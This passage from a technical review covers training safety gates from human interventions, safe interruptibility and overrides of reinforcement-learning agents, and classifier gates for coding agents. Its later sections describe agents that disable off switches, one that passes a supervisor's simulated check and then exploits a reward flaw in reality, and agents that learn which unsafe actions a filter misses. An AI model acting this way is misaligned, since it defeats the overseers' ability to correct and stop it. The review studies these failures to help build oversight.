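| Learning with supervisors' delay labels | 34% | 928 |
| The same, with rough delay labels | 58% | 706 |
| The same, without extra unsupervised runs | 50% | 833 |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 510 |
| Treating only the steps just before a takeover as bad | 100% | 130 |

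The 50% figure is the fairer comparison with HG-DAgger, because the full method also learned from crashes in runs that nobody supervised. The gains were smaller on a roundabout and at a junction. Zhu and colleagues assume that supervisors become more tolerant as the agent improves, and they set their targets for the human supervisors accordingly. The participants who corrected the competent arm sooner did the opposite, so a designer can't safely assume either pattern without measuring it.

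### Differences between supervisors

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people identical recordings of a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Each person could step in once per tunnel by giving the robot a new waypoint. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, usually when the robot stopped or came close to a wall, while experienced operators gave it time to recover.

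The researchers then ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and compared the result with leaving the robot alone. The robot explored significantly more of the tunnels after help from experienced and intermediate operators than it did by itself. Help from novices made no significant difference. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better without help. Only five participants counted as experienced, so the estimate for that group is rough.

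Training a gate on all these supervisors together produces a rule that none of them follows. For example, if all 11 novices stop the robot at some moment and the other 16 supervisors let it continue, the gate learns a score of 0.41 for that moment. Giving more weight to confident supervisors would not help much, because novices rated their confidence about as high (7.0 out of 10) as experienced operators did (6.8), while intermediates rated theirs at 4.2.

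One alternative is to standardise the supervision. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected robot learning, so it prescribes a single operator and a written protocol. After the first few episodes, the operator lets the robot explore when it strays badly, and steps in early only once it has strayed twice at the same place. This may be good for the agent, but the log would mislead a gate trained on it, because the first two severe deviations are recorded as allowed.

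Another option is to model each teacher's style. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (2021) describes a network that learns whether a teacher reacts early or late and steers too much or too little, and then corrects the labels. A first test used artificial drivers with fixed styles, and the researchers could calculate the right steering angle from the car's position and its goal, whereas usually nobody knows the right label for danger.

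### When people step in, and how well they correct

Much research on interventions uses simulated supervisors, so its conclusions depend on whether real people behave as the simulation assumes. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested that assumption in the Q-OIL study of November 2026. Eight people with experience controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers trained a reference agent, whose value function V* estimates how close any state is to success.

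People took over after V* had levelled off or fallen, not because a single action was bad. The difference in value between the robot's action and the best available one was about the same in the states where people took over and in those where they didn't. This contradicts the rule behind most of the RLIF simulations, which Luo and colleagues had warned might not represent real people. It also contradicts MILE's assumption that only the current state matters.

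A larger study gives partial support. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people, and predicted when the corrections came better from seven features of the robot's motion than from a single measure of efficiency. But both models received the whole history of the movement, so the comparison doesn't show how much the history matters. Leaving out the distance to the goal improved the predictions, which suggests that people attend more to how the robot moves than to how far it has to go.

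Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored the quality of each correction by the number of steps n that the reference agent would need to reach the goal after it:

suboptimality(s, a) = n(s, a) / n(s, best action)

On average, reaching success took 3.16 times as many steps after a correction as after the best action, and 1.91 times as many after an action from a complete human demonstration. If the best action leads to success in 20 steps, that means about 63 steps after a correction and 38 after a demonstrated action. In 30% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from success than when the person took control.

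Finally, people often seemed to pursue a different solution from the agent's, such as grasping an object from the left when the agent later learned to grasp it from the right. The researchers infer this from the reference agent's Q-values. In the states where people intervened, these values were higher for the action the agent eventually learned than for the person's action, although the people and the trained agent had similar success rates. Such a takeover gives the gate a wrong label, because the agent's action may have been the start of a good grasp.

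### The progress-based model of timing

The study turns the first finding into a simple model of when people intervene:

P(intervene) = α if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

Here α is the higher probability, which applies when progress has stalled. The best fit used a lookback of nine steps and a threshold δ of −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the fitted model responds to a fall in value rather than to a standstill.

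In the held-out data, people intervened at about 8.4% of steps. The table converts the published rates into counts for 10,000 steps, which would include 837 interventions.

| Model | Interventions predicted (of 837) | False predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 70 | 767 |
| Quality of the current action | 376 | about 2,930 |
| Recent progress | 507 | about 2,390 |

The progress model does best, but five out of six of its predictions are wrong, so it would make a poor gate. It is meant to stand in for people when researchers compare learning algorithms. Four people supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success. Simulated supervisors that followed the progress model produced the same ranking (a Spearman correlation of 1.0), but those that followed the other two models did not.

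Six algorithms can come in 720 different orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the match is with only four people's results, and two of the algorithms, HIL-SERL and RLIF, failed to learn in the time allowed, which makes the order between them nearly meaningless. The main findings held for all eight participants in the first study, but they were all experienced, and the protocol partly determined the result by having them step in when the robot was failing or making insufficient progress. The tasks also weren't dangerous, and people may well stop a robot for a single bad action that is about to hurt someone.

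### Treating corrections as hints

If corrections are often clumsy, an agent shouldn't simply imitate them. Q-OIL, the learning method built on the study, uses them to suggest where the agent should explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus b, and training moves two critics towards these values:

task critic: r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

optimistic critic: r + b + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The agent mostly chooses actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, with a weak tendency to imitate the corrections. As takeovers become rare, so do the bonuses, and the task reward becomes the main influence on the agent's behaviour.

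The second critic keeps the bonus from rewarding mistakes. Suppose b is 0.025, γ is 0.99 and a takeover lasts 20 steps. With a single critic, the value of a mistake just before the takeover would rise by about 0.45, because it leads to 20 bonuses. Completing the task is worth only 1, so the agent could learn to make such mistakes. In Q-OIL, the optimistic critic uses the task critic's estimate of future value, which contains no bonuses, so the mistake gains no value from them.

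A real two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts. A method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning never succeeded, and it needed human control for 25% of training steps, compared with 18% for Q-OIL. When simulated corrections were flawless, imitation methods did about as well as Q-OIL, so its advantage comes from tolerating bad corrections. Q-OIL improves the agent and doesn't produce a gate. A gate can't treat a stop as a hint the way Q-OIL treats corrections, because it has no task reward to show whether the stop was right.

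### The harm that nobody observes

Suppose a supervisor watches 1,000 actions and stops 100 of them, 30 of which would have caused harm. Because none of the 100 ran, the log records them all the same way and doesn't show how many of the stops were needed. A gate trained on these stops learns to block all 100 actions, including the 70 harmless ones, and it looks perfect when tested against the same supervisor's decisions.

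Training a safety critic on outcomes doesn't remove the problem if a supervisor was blocking actions while the data were collected. For example, suppose 39 of 1,000 proposed actions were dangerous, and the supervisor blocked 100 actions, including 30 of the dangerous ones. If the other nine caused harm, the risk in the critic's data is nine in 900, or 1%, although 3.9% of the proposed actions were dangerous.

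Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of outcome Y among cases with recorded features X where the human decision D let people observe the outcome. The designer wants P(Y | X), the chance among all cases with those features. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process it is meant to improve.

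### When the habit is worth copying

A supervisor's needless stops are sometimes worth keeping in the data. If the aim is to save the supervisor's attention, a robot can learn from them what worries people and avoid doing it.

McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, tried this with simulated vehicles. They assumed that a supervisor predicts a vehicle's path from a mental model of how sharply it can turn. Someone who underestimates its turning ability will expect a crash too early. The learning algorithm therefore tries out several turning rates. For each, it computes a safety value V(x) for every position where the person stepped in, and fits a normal distribution:

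V(x) ~ N(μ, σ²)

The method chooses the turning rate that makes the observed stops most probable. The level μ marks the edge of the person's safe set, the positions from which they believe the vehicle can still avoid the obstacle. People were cautious, making 397 of the 440 recorded stops (90%) while the vehicle could still have turned away.

In the main test, vehicles crossed a screen full of obstacles and failed to detect an obstacle 20% of the time. The supervisor had to guess from the vehicles' movements which obstacles they had missed, and remove those. A removal was unnecessary if the nearby vehicles had detected the obstacle and would have avoided it.

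| Where the vehicles began to turn | Average needless interventions |
|---|---|
| At the edge of the true safe set | 12.54 |
| At the edge of the supervisor's own safe set | 7.31 |
| As if each obstacle were twice its real size | 4.68 |

The drop from 12.54 to 7.31 was statistically significant (p = 0.0328). If a vehicle always turns before the supervisor starts to worry, its failures are easier to recognise, because a vehicle that keeps going straight has probably not detected the obstacle.

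The cautious rule did at least as well as the learned one, and the difference between 7.31 and 4.68 was not significant. But for 9 of the 11 supervisors, the learned rule produced shorter detours. It also adapted to individual supervisors. Three had safe sets that resembled the true one, three had safe sets that resembled the cautious one, and five preferred gradual early turns. The measures of trust did not improve significantly.

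McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose learned safe set was less cautious than the true one. Copying the remaining people was harmless apart from some wasted distance, whereas a vehicle that copied an overconfident person could crash.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

Several supervisors can reveal some of the outcomes that one supervisor hides. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that a case whose outcome one person's decision conceals might have had a known outcome under somebody else. In the earlier example, suppose a more lenient supervisor watches another 1,000 actions of the same kind and stops only 40, all of a sort that the strict supervisor would also have stopped. If 12 of the allowed actions now cause harm instead of nine, the 60 extra ones included about three dangerous actions, and 57 of the strict supervisor's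 stops were needless. (With real data, the difference between nine and 12 could easily be chance, so the logs would have to be much larger.)

Stopping an action can be the right decision even if the action turns out to have been harmless. Each of those 60 actions had a 5% chance of causing harm, so if nobody could tell the three harmful ones from the other 57, stopping them all was right as long as a miss is more than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

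The comparison gives no information about the 40 actions that both supervisors stop. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) proposes learning from human decisions where experts agree consistently, and from observed outcomes elsewhere. In the example, 27 of the 40 actions would have caused harm, so a gate trained on the supervisors' agreement would mislabel the other 13. Experts may agree because they share knowledge, or because they share a habit, such as one they all learned from the same instructor.

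Simulation can provide an outcome for every stop. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, a driverless car company, did this for 6.1 million miles of test driving with an operator behind the wheel. After each takeover, engineers ran the car's software in simulation from the moment before the operator took over to find out where the car would have gone. If that path crossed the recorded path of another road user, they replaced the recording with a model of how that person would have reacted. This step matters because, for example, a driver following the car might have braked if the car had slowed down.

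More than 99.9% of the takeovers would not have led to any contact. Most had nothing to do with safety, so this figure does not measure how often operators made needless emergency stops. The whole data set, which also includes 65,000 miles without an operator, contains 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive, because a different model of human reactions could turn a near miss into a collision.

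The Waymo data also show how few dangerous examples a log of careful driving contains. The Blocker in Pong needed 120 catastrophes. The Waymo data include 29 simulated contacts in 6.1 million miles, so collecting 120 would take about 25 million miles. None of the contacts was severe, and none involved the car striking a pedestrian or cyclist. Simulating the takeovers can't fill that gap, because it can only replay situations that the cars encountered. No published experiment seems to have measured how many accidents a learned gate would miss because its teachers never met that kind of danger. The lack of severe events is also only limited evidence of safety, since zero in 6.1 million miles is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one every 2 million miles.

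### Telling a supervisor's bias from a supervisor's knowledge

A stop that looks needless from the gate's inputs may rest on something the supervisor noticed and the sensors did not record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that selective labels are harder to deal with when people act on unrecorded information, and in some cases its results narrow the answer only to a range. Without further assumptions, the log of 1,000 actions shows only that between nine and 109 of them were dangerous, depending on whether none or all of the 100 stopped actions would have caused harm.

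To narrow the range, researchers need the outcomes of some stopped actions and of allowed actions that look the same to the gate. Suppose they run 500 of each. If 25% of the stopped actions cause harm and only 1% of the allowed ones do, the supervisor knew something missing from the gate's input, and the designer should look for a sensor that captures it. If both rates are 1%, the stops reflect a habit, and the designer can relabel them. Several people could then judge the same moments and give their reasons, which would show whether one person has the habit or all of them do.

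A simulator can run the stopped actions safely, but its results can be wrong. If a supervisor stops an arm because its motor sounds strained, and the simulation contains only what the cameras recorded, the simulated arm will finish its movement without trouble and the stop will look like bias. At least some of the stopped actions, chosen at random, therefore have to run on the real machine, in a task where a failure does little damage, such as pouring rice.

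## What an agent learns when its actions are overridden

Overrides can distort what an agent learns, even when each one is sensible. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch a box from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts down the robot outside and carries it in, so the trip earns nothing. Fetching is then worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to discourage it from going out.

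Overrides distort learning because the agent learns from the outcome of an action it did not choose. The effect depends on the learning algorithm. The agent may learn as if the gate had not intervened. It may come to rely on the gate and keep proposing dangerous actions, because the gate always replaces them. Or it may learn to avoid the gate by staying away from places where it fires, finding dangerous actions that it misses, or switching it off.

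### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong want an agent that neither resists overrides nor seeks them. They treat an override as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of an event in the world:

π′(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_int(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

I(s) is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and π_int is the fallback policy. This is the same mixture of policies used earlier to describe human supervisors, with an added factor θ, between 0 and 1, that limits how often an interruption takes effect when the situation calls for one.

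An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. This must be possible for any fallback policy and any rule about when to interrupt, while θ, the probability that an interruption takes effect when the rule calls for one, rises to 1 over time. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep going out to fetch boxes, however often people carried it back in.

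The limit θ has to start below 1 because if a supervisor always stops the agent at the same point, the agent never learns what its own action there would have led to. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ = 1 − c/ln t, where t is the number of steps so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, about 7% of due interruptions still fail to take effect after a million steps. A smaller c reduces that share but slows learning. This failure rate may be acceptable when the interruptions are for convenience, but not when they keep a robot from driving off a cliff.

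Indifference to interruptions is not always desirable. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people shut down every night at 2 a.m. Such an agent should prepare for the shutdown to minimize harm to the work in progress.

### The modified-action process and its two incentives

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to many other ways of changing an agent's actions. Their modified-action Markov decision process is an ordinary decision process with one addition, the action-selection function:

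P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a gate, it equals π(a | s). If a gate replaces every dangerous proposal with braking, it is zero for the dangerous actions, and their probability under π is added to that of braking.

The function depends on the agent's whole policy, not only on the action it currently proposes. It can therefore describe a supervisor who tests the agent in a simulator before letting it act, or one who inspects its neural network's activity. It also covers damage, such as a worn motor that no longer carries out the commanded movement.

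When overrides reduce an agent's reward, the agent can avoid them in two ways. An adversarial state incentive favours moving to states where overrides are less restrictive, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. An adversarial policy incentive favours changing the current proposal, or how the policy looks to an overseer, so that the gate does not fire. The name is a little misleading, because this second incentive can lead an agent to stop proposing dangerous actions, but it can also lead the agent to find dangerous actions that the gate lets through.

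### Why some algorithms disable the off switch

Suppose a robot can go straight through a doorway to a goal worth 10. Half the time, a supervisor stops it in the doorway and the run ends with nothing. The robot can also disable the stopping mechanism first, which costs 1. With no discounting, the average rewards are

direct route: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

disable first: 10 − 1 = 9

An algorithm that directly maximises reward compares these totals and disables the mechanism. Evolution strategies work this way. They test many variants of a policy and favour those that earn the most reward, without evaluating individual steps.

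Q-learning builds up its values one step at a time. After each step, it moves the value of the action that ran towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

In the doorway, "continue" earns 10 whenever the robot executes it, and "stop" earns 0. When the supervisor steps in, Q-learning updates the value of "stop" and leaves "continue" at 10. One step earlier, it uses the higher of these two values, so it values the direct route at 10 and disabling the mechanism at 9. The robot therefore takes the direct route, where the supervisor still stops it half the time.

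Q-learning's target comes from the Bellman optimality equation, which has no term for the gate and assumes that the agent can take the best action at every later step. Langlois and Everitt prove that, for any action-selection function, Q-learning converges to the values it would have learned with no gate, as long as every action is still executed from time to time in every state.

Another algorithm, Sarsa, uses the value of one particular next action instead of the maximum:

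r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The result depends on which next action, a′, goes into the formula. If a′ is the action that actually ran, it is "stop" half the time, so the direct route is worth 5 and the robot disables the mechanism. Langlois and Everitt call this version empirical Sarsa. In virtual Sarsa, a′ is an action drawn from the agent's own policy, whether or not it ran. A trained robot would choose "continue", so the direct route is worth 10 and the robot leaves the mechanism alone. Orseau and Armstrong had made Sarsa safely interruptible with the same change.

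Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but chooses its current action as if that action were certain to be executed. It therefore has an adversarial state incentive but no adversarial policy incentive. For some gates, its equations have no solution.

### Passing the test and cheating afterwards

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms on a task where a supervisor checks the agent's behaviour in a simulation. The agent first chooses between simulation and reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. In the simulation, doing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, the supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent gets a reward of −3.

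Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards in the table follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
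| Evolution strategy | Reality | Does the task honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and was honest everywhere would earn 1.8. The evolution strategy found a policy that passes the supervisor's test and then exploits the flaw in reality. The algorithm only favours policies that earn more, so no step of it involves planning to deceive anyone. Q-learning earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that its agent may be preferable because its open attempts to cheat show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

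The experiments also included two small grid worlds. In one, the agent could press a button to disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves were then random and it had trouble reaching its goal. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. The virtual Sarsa result is the least certain, because individual runs switched between strategies late in training.

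An agent that ignores every change to its actions also ignores damage to itself. Q-learning values each state as though the agent will keep full control of its actions, so it does not account for the loss of control that follows drinking the whisky. For the same reason, a robot trained with it would not learn to avoid heat that weakens its motors.

A designer can sometimes make the agent treat the two cases differently by choosing which action to log. Q-learning ignores the change if the log contains the action that ran. If the log contains the action the agent proposed, Q-learning treats the change as part of the environment and adapts to it. A robot could log executed actions when a supervisor overrides it and proposed actions when a motor fails, but the designer has to know which happened. The method also can't handle a change that depends on the whole policy, as in the simulation test.

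### Whether to record the proposed or the executed action

In the doorway example, recording the proposed action removes Q-learning's indifference. Half of the proposals to "continue" now lead to nothing, so the value of "continue" falls to 5 and the robot disables the mechanism. Recovery RL credits the proposed action, but the usual advice for shields is to credit the executed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same advice for safety filters.

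Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, point out that on-policy algorithms need the proposed action because they learn only from the current policy's own choices. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used example, raises or lowers the probability of actions that the policy selected, and the policy may have given the fallback action almost no chance. Off-policy algorithms can use either the proposed action or the fallback.

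In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) also train with PPO on proposed actions. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that trains the policy on the proposed action. It also trains a model to predict how the robot will move, using the executed action because that is the one that moved the robot.

Crediting the proposed action is correct if Q stands for the value of proposing an action with the gate in place. This is the right value to learn for an agent that will always work behind the same gate, but not for one that should behave as if the gate were absent.

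### Penalties for blocked proposals

Recording proposals causes another problem when the gate replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose a filter limits a robot to 1 metre per second. Proposals of 1.2, 3 and 10 metres per second all produce the same movement and reward, so the agent can't learn from them that 1.2 is closer to being safe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

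Markgraf and colleagues compare two designs for training an agent with a filter that overrides its actions. The filter can be part of the environment, where the agent sees only its effects, or it can be the last layer of the policy, so that training calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one. They prove that the best achievable return is the same in both designs. In the second, however, part of the training signal is lost to aliasing, where the filter maps different proposals to the same action. If raising a proposal from 3 to 3.1 metres per second doesn't change the robot's speed, the calculated gradient is zero. In their experiments, aliasing harmed the second design more than the first, but with suitable corrections the second matched or outperformed the first.

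The usual correction for a filter in the environment is a penalty that grows with the size of the override:

new reward = r − w × (proposed action − executed action)²

With w at 0.1, the three proposals cost 0.004, 0.4 and 8.1, which gives the agent a reason to move back towards the limit.

But the penalty also gives the agent a reason to avoid the gate. In the doorway example, a penalty of 2 for each interruption lowers the value of the direct route from 5 to 4, while the value of disabling the mechanism stays at 9. If the log contains executed actions instead, the penalty lowers only the value of "stop", and Q-learning still assigns the direct route a value of 10. A penalty in the reward therefore can't teach this agent to propose fewer blocked actions while keeping it indifferent to the gate.

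The Road Runner agent received a penalty for every block and still found a place where the Blocker misjudged the danger. An agent can also avoid penalties by abandoning the task, as the lunar lander did by never landing. Some methods that Markgraf and colleagues review put the penalty in the policy's training loss instead of the reward. This penalty applies only to the current proposal, so it does not by itself reward the agent for reaching states where the gate is inactive.

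### Removing the gate after training

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how much an agent comes to depend on its filter. They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight while staying within limits on its position, speed and tilt. The allowed area was slightly smaller than the figure, so the drone could not follow the path exactly without breaking the limits. The highest possible return was 250.

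| Training | Return with the filter | Return without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

When the penalty was small, the drone flew best with the filter on and was almost useless with it off. At a penalty weight of 10 or more, it flew equally well either way. Every version still broke the safety limits once the filter was off, though less often with larger penalties. During training, the filter reduced the share of steps that broke a limit from 83% to 0.2%.

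In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the filter and the penalty. They tested each version of their agent on crossing a flat world full of obstacles, using 1,000 random layouts.

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not reported | 91.9% |
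| Neither | Not reported | 51.4% |

Without the filter, the agent trained with only the filter did worse than one with no safety training. It had never hit an obstacle during training, so it had no incentive to learn to steer around them. The penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement in success without the filter, since the difference between 92.7% and 91.9% could easily be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the movement, the combination had a clearer advantage, with 91.7% against 87.6%. They also used the combination to train a humanoid robot, which then climbed stairs 30 cm high without a filter.

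Adding a filter to an agent that trained without one can also work badly. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of simulated four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a field. A robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. Adding a filter to agents that had trained without it raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, the best of these agents dropped from a 68% win rate to 46%. The agents kept proposing unsafe actions, and the filter kept interrupting them. An agent that had trained with the filter won 76.5% of its games in the original version and avoided violations in 90%.

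An agent that is overridden less often may still need its gate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter made fewer corrections to a drifting car as training went on. An agent may need fewer corrections because it drives more safely or because it has learned which unsafe actions the filter misses. Accidents with the filter on would reveal those misses, but measuring how much the agent depends on the filter requires trials without help, such as the unaided periods in UniIntervene++.

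### When a filter costs no performance

If the gate stays on permanently, dependence matters less, and the main concern is how much the gate reduces reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter doesn't reduce reward in the long run. Like a worst-case shield, a perfect filter changes an action only if the action could take the agent out of the safe set, the states from which it can avoid failure forever.

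The proof compares filtered policies with safe ones. If a policy proposes only safe actions, the filter leaves them unchanged and the policy earns the same reward as it would without the filter. The best filtered policy must therefore do at least as well as the best safe policy. It can't do better, because only safe actions get through the filter. Oh and colleagues also show that training is safe from the first step, and that an algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary decision processes still converges with the filter in place.

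The result depends on several assumptions. A perfect filter must exist, and the same filter must run during and after training. Every training run must start in the safe set. The rewards must be bounded, and neither the rewards nor the environment's behaviour may change over time. The training algorithm must also get close to the best filtered policy.

"No cost" means that the agent loses no reward compared with the best policy that never fails. An agent that accepted some crashes might earn more. The probability of failure must be exactly zero, so in the corridor beside lava, the safe set would contain only the last cell along the wall.

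The proof also does not require the agent's own proposals to be safe, so it does not show that the agent would be safe without the filter. Safe interruptibility instead aims for the agent to learn the policy that would be best without interruptions.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with two tasks. One filter simulated each proposed action, followed by the fallback, and checked whether the car could still stop safely. With this filter, the car broke no safety rule in any of the five training runs for each task. A filter that relied on a learned safety value allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with two comparison methods that had no filter. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the comparison methods.

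Wu and colleagues extend the proof to games between two players who both have perfect filters. If neither player can gain by changing strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. They leave open what can be guaranteed for imperfect filters. Zhang and colleagues likewise state that the perfect-filter result does not cover their learned filter. In tests on a simulated humanoid that had to walk without entering a protected area, their filter still achieved a safety rate of 99.95% and 97% of the reward earned without a filter.

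Their filter can also act when no safe action exists, a case the proof doesn't cover. It then looks for the action with the smallest predicted peak harm. When someone pushed the humanoid hard towards a space that represented a person, the humanoid gave up its balance and fell away from that space.

Even one missed action can invalidate the argument that a filter keeps the agent safe without reducing its performance. If a filter allows a dangerous action that earns more reward than any safe one, the best policy under that filter takes the dangerous action. A better learning algorithm would then be more likely to find that policy. The same problem arises if the agent can switch the filter off and the filter classifies doing so as safe.

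### From small tables to large neural networks

The proofs about Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of states, a separate table entry for every state and action, and infinitely many visits to each entry. Large neural networks meet none of these conditions. A network uses the same weights for many states, so an update after an override in one doorway can change its estimates for other doorways. If the gate always blocks an action, the network's value for that action is a guess based on its other values. Overrides may still have little effect on what Q-learning with a network learns, but the proofs don't guarantee this.

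Many large networks are trained with policy-gradient methods such as PPO instead of Q-learning. These methods adjust the agent's proposals according to the rewards that followed, including any reward lost to an override, and in this respect they resemble direct reward maximisation. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. The drone and the obstacle-avoiding agent both used PPO, and both came to depend on their filters when the penalty was small or absent. Without evidence to the contrary, it is reasonable to expect an agent trained with these methods to adapt to its gate.

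In networks of any size, if an override lowers the return that training credits to a proposed action, training favours behaviour that avoids the override. Whether the agent learns such behaviour depends partly on whether it ever tries it. A robot that never touches the stopping mechanism can't learn that disabling it raises its return. Langlois and Everitt's agents explored a small grid for 100 million steps, which gave them many chances to press the button by accident. A large language model's training text includes descriptions of off switches, so the model could try to disable one without first doing so by accident.

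## Learned gates and human approvers compared on coding agents

Coding agents are large language models that write software, run it and fix what fails. Companies train them partly by reinforcement learning. The agents work on real files and servers through shell commands (typed instructions that control a computer), and one wrong command can delete a project or publish a password. As a safeguard, Anthropic's coding agent originally asked its user to approve every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

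In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began offering a gate in place of that person. Each gate is a language model that applies written rules about what to block to the proposed action. Neither was trained on one supervisor's interventions, like the Blocker of Saunders and colleagues, or on users' takeovers, like the models that predict when web users will step in. The gates therefore don't reproduce a particular person's slow reactions or needless stops. Their errors come from gaps in the written rules and from the underlying model misinterpreting what a user meant.

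### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of approval fatigue. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse when they read something closely. A quarter of interactive sessions also began with permission checks turned off.

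*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) provides independent support for this, using 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general drop in standards can't explain the change.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices did this more often than those who didn't.

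Besides causing fatigue, approval prompts may not contain enough information for a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the computer run whatever code the script contains.

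Approvals are poor training data for a gate. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the person may have been tired of answering.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions run without review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review because the user can inspect and undo them later. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the gate.

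The gate has two stages. The first quickly allows or blocks the action, with an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons step by step about the same action before deciding. Anthropic measured both error rates, using its employees' actions for the first two columns of the table and artificial attempts to leak data for the third.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overreaching actions) | Misses (1,000 artificial data leaks) |
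|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user authorised. In 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cuts false alarms from 850 to 40. But it also releases about a tenth of the overreaching actions, which the first stage had stopped.

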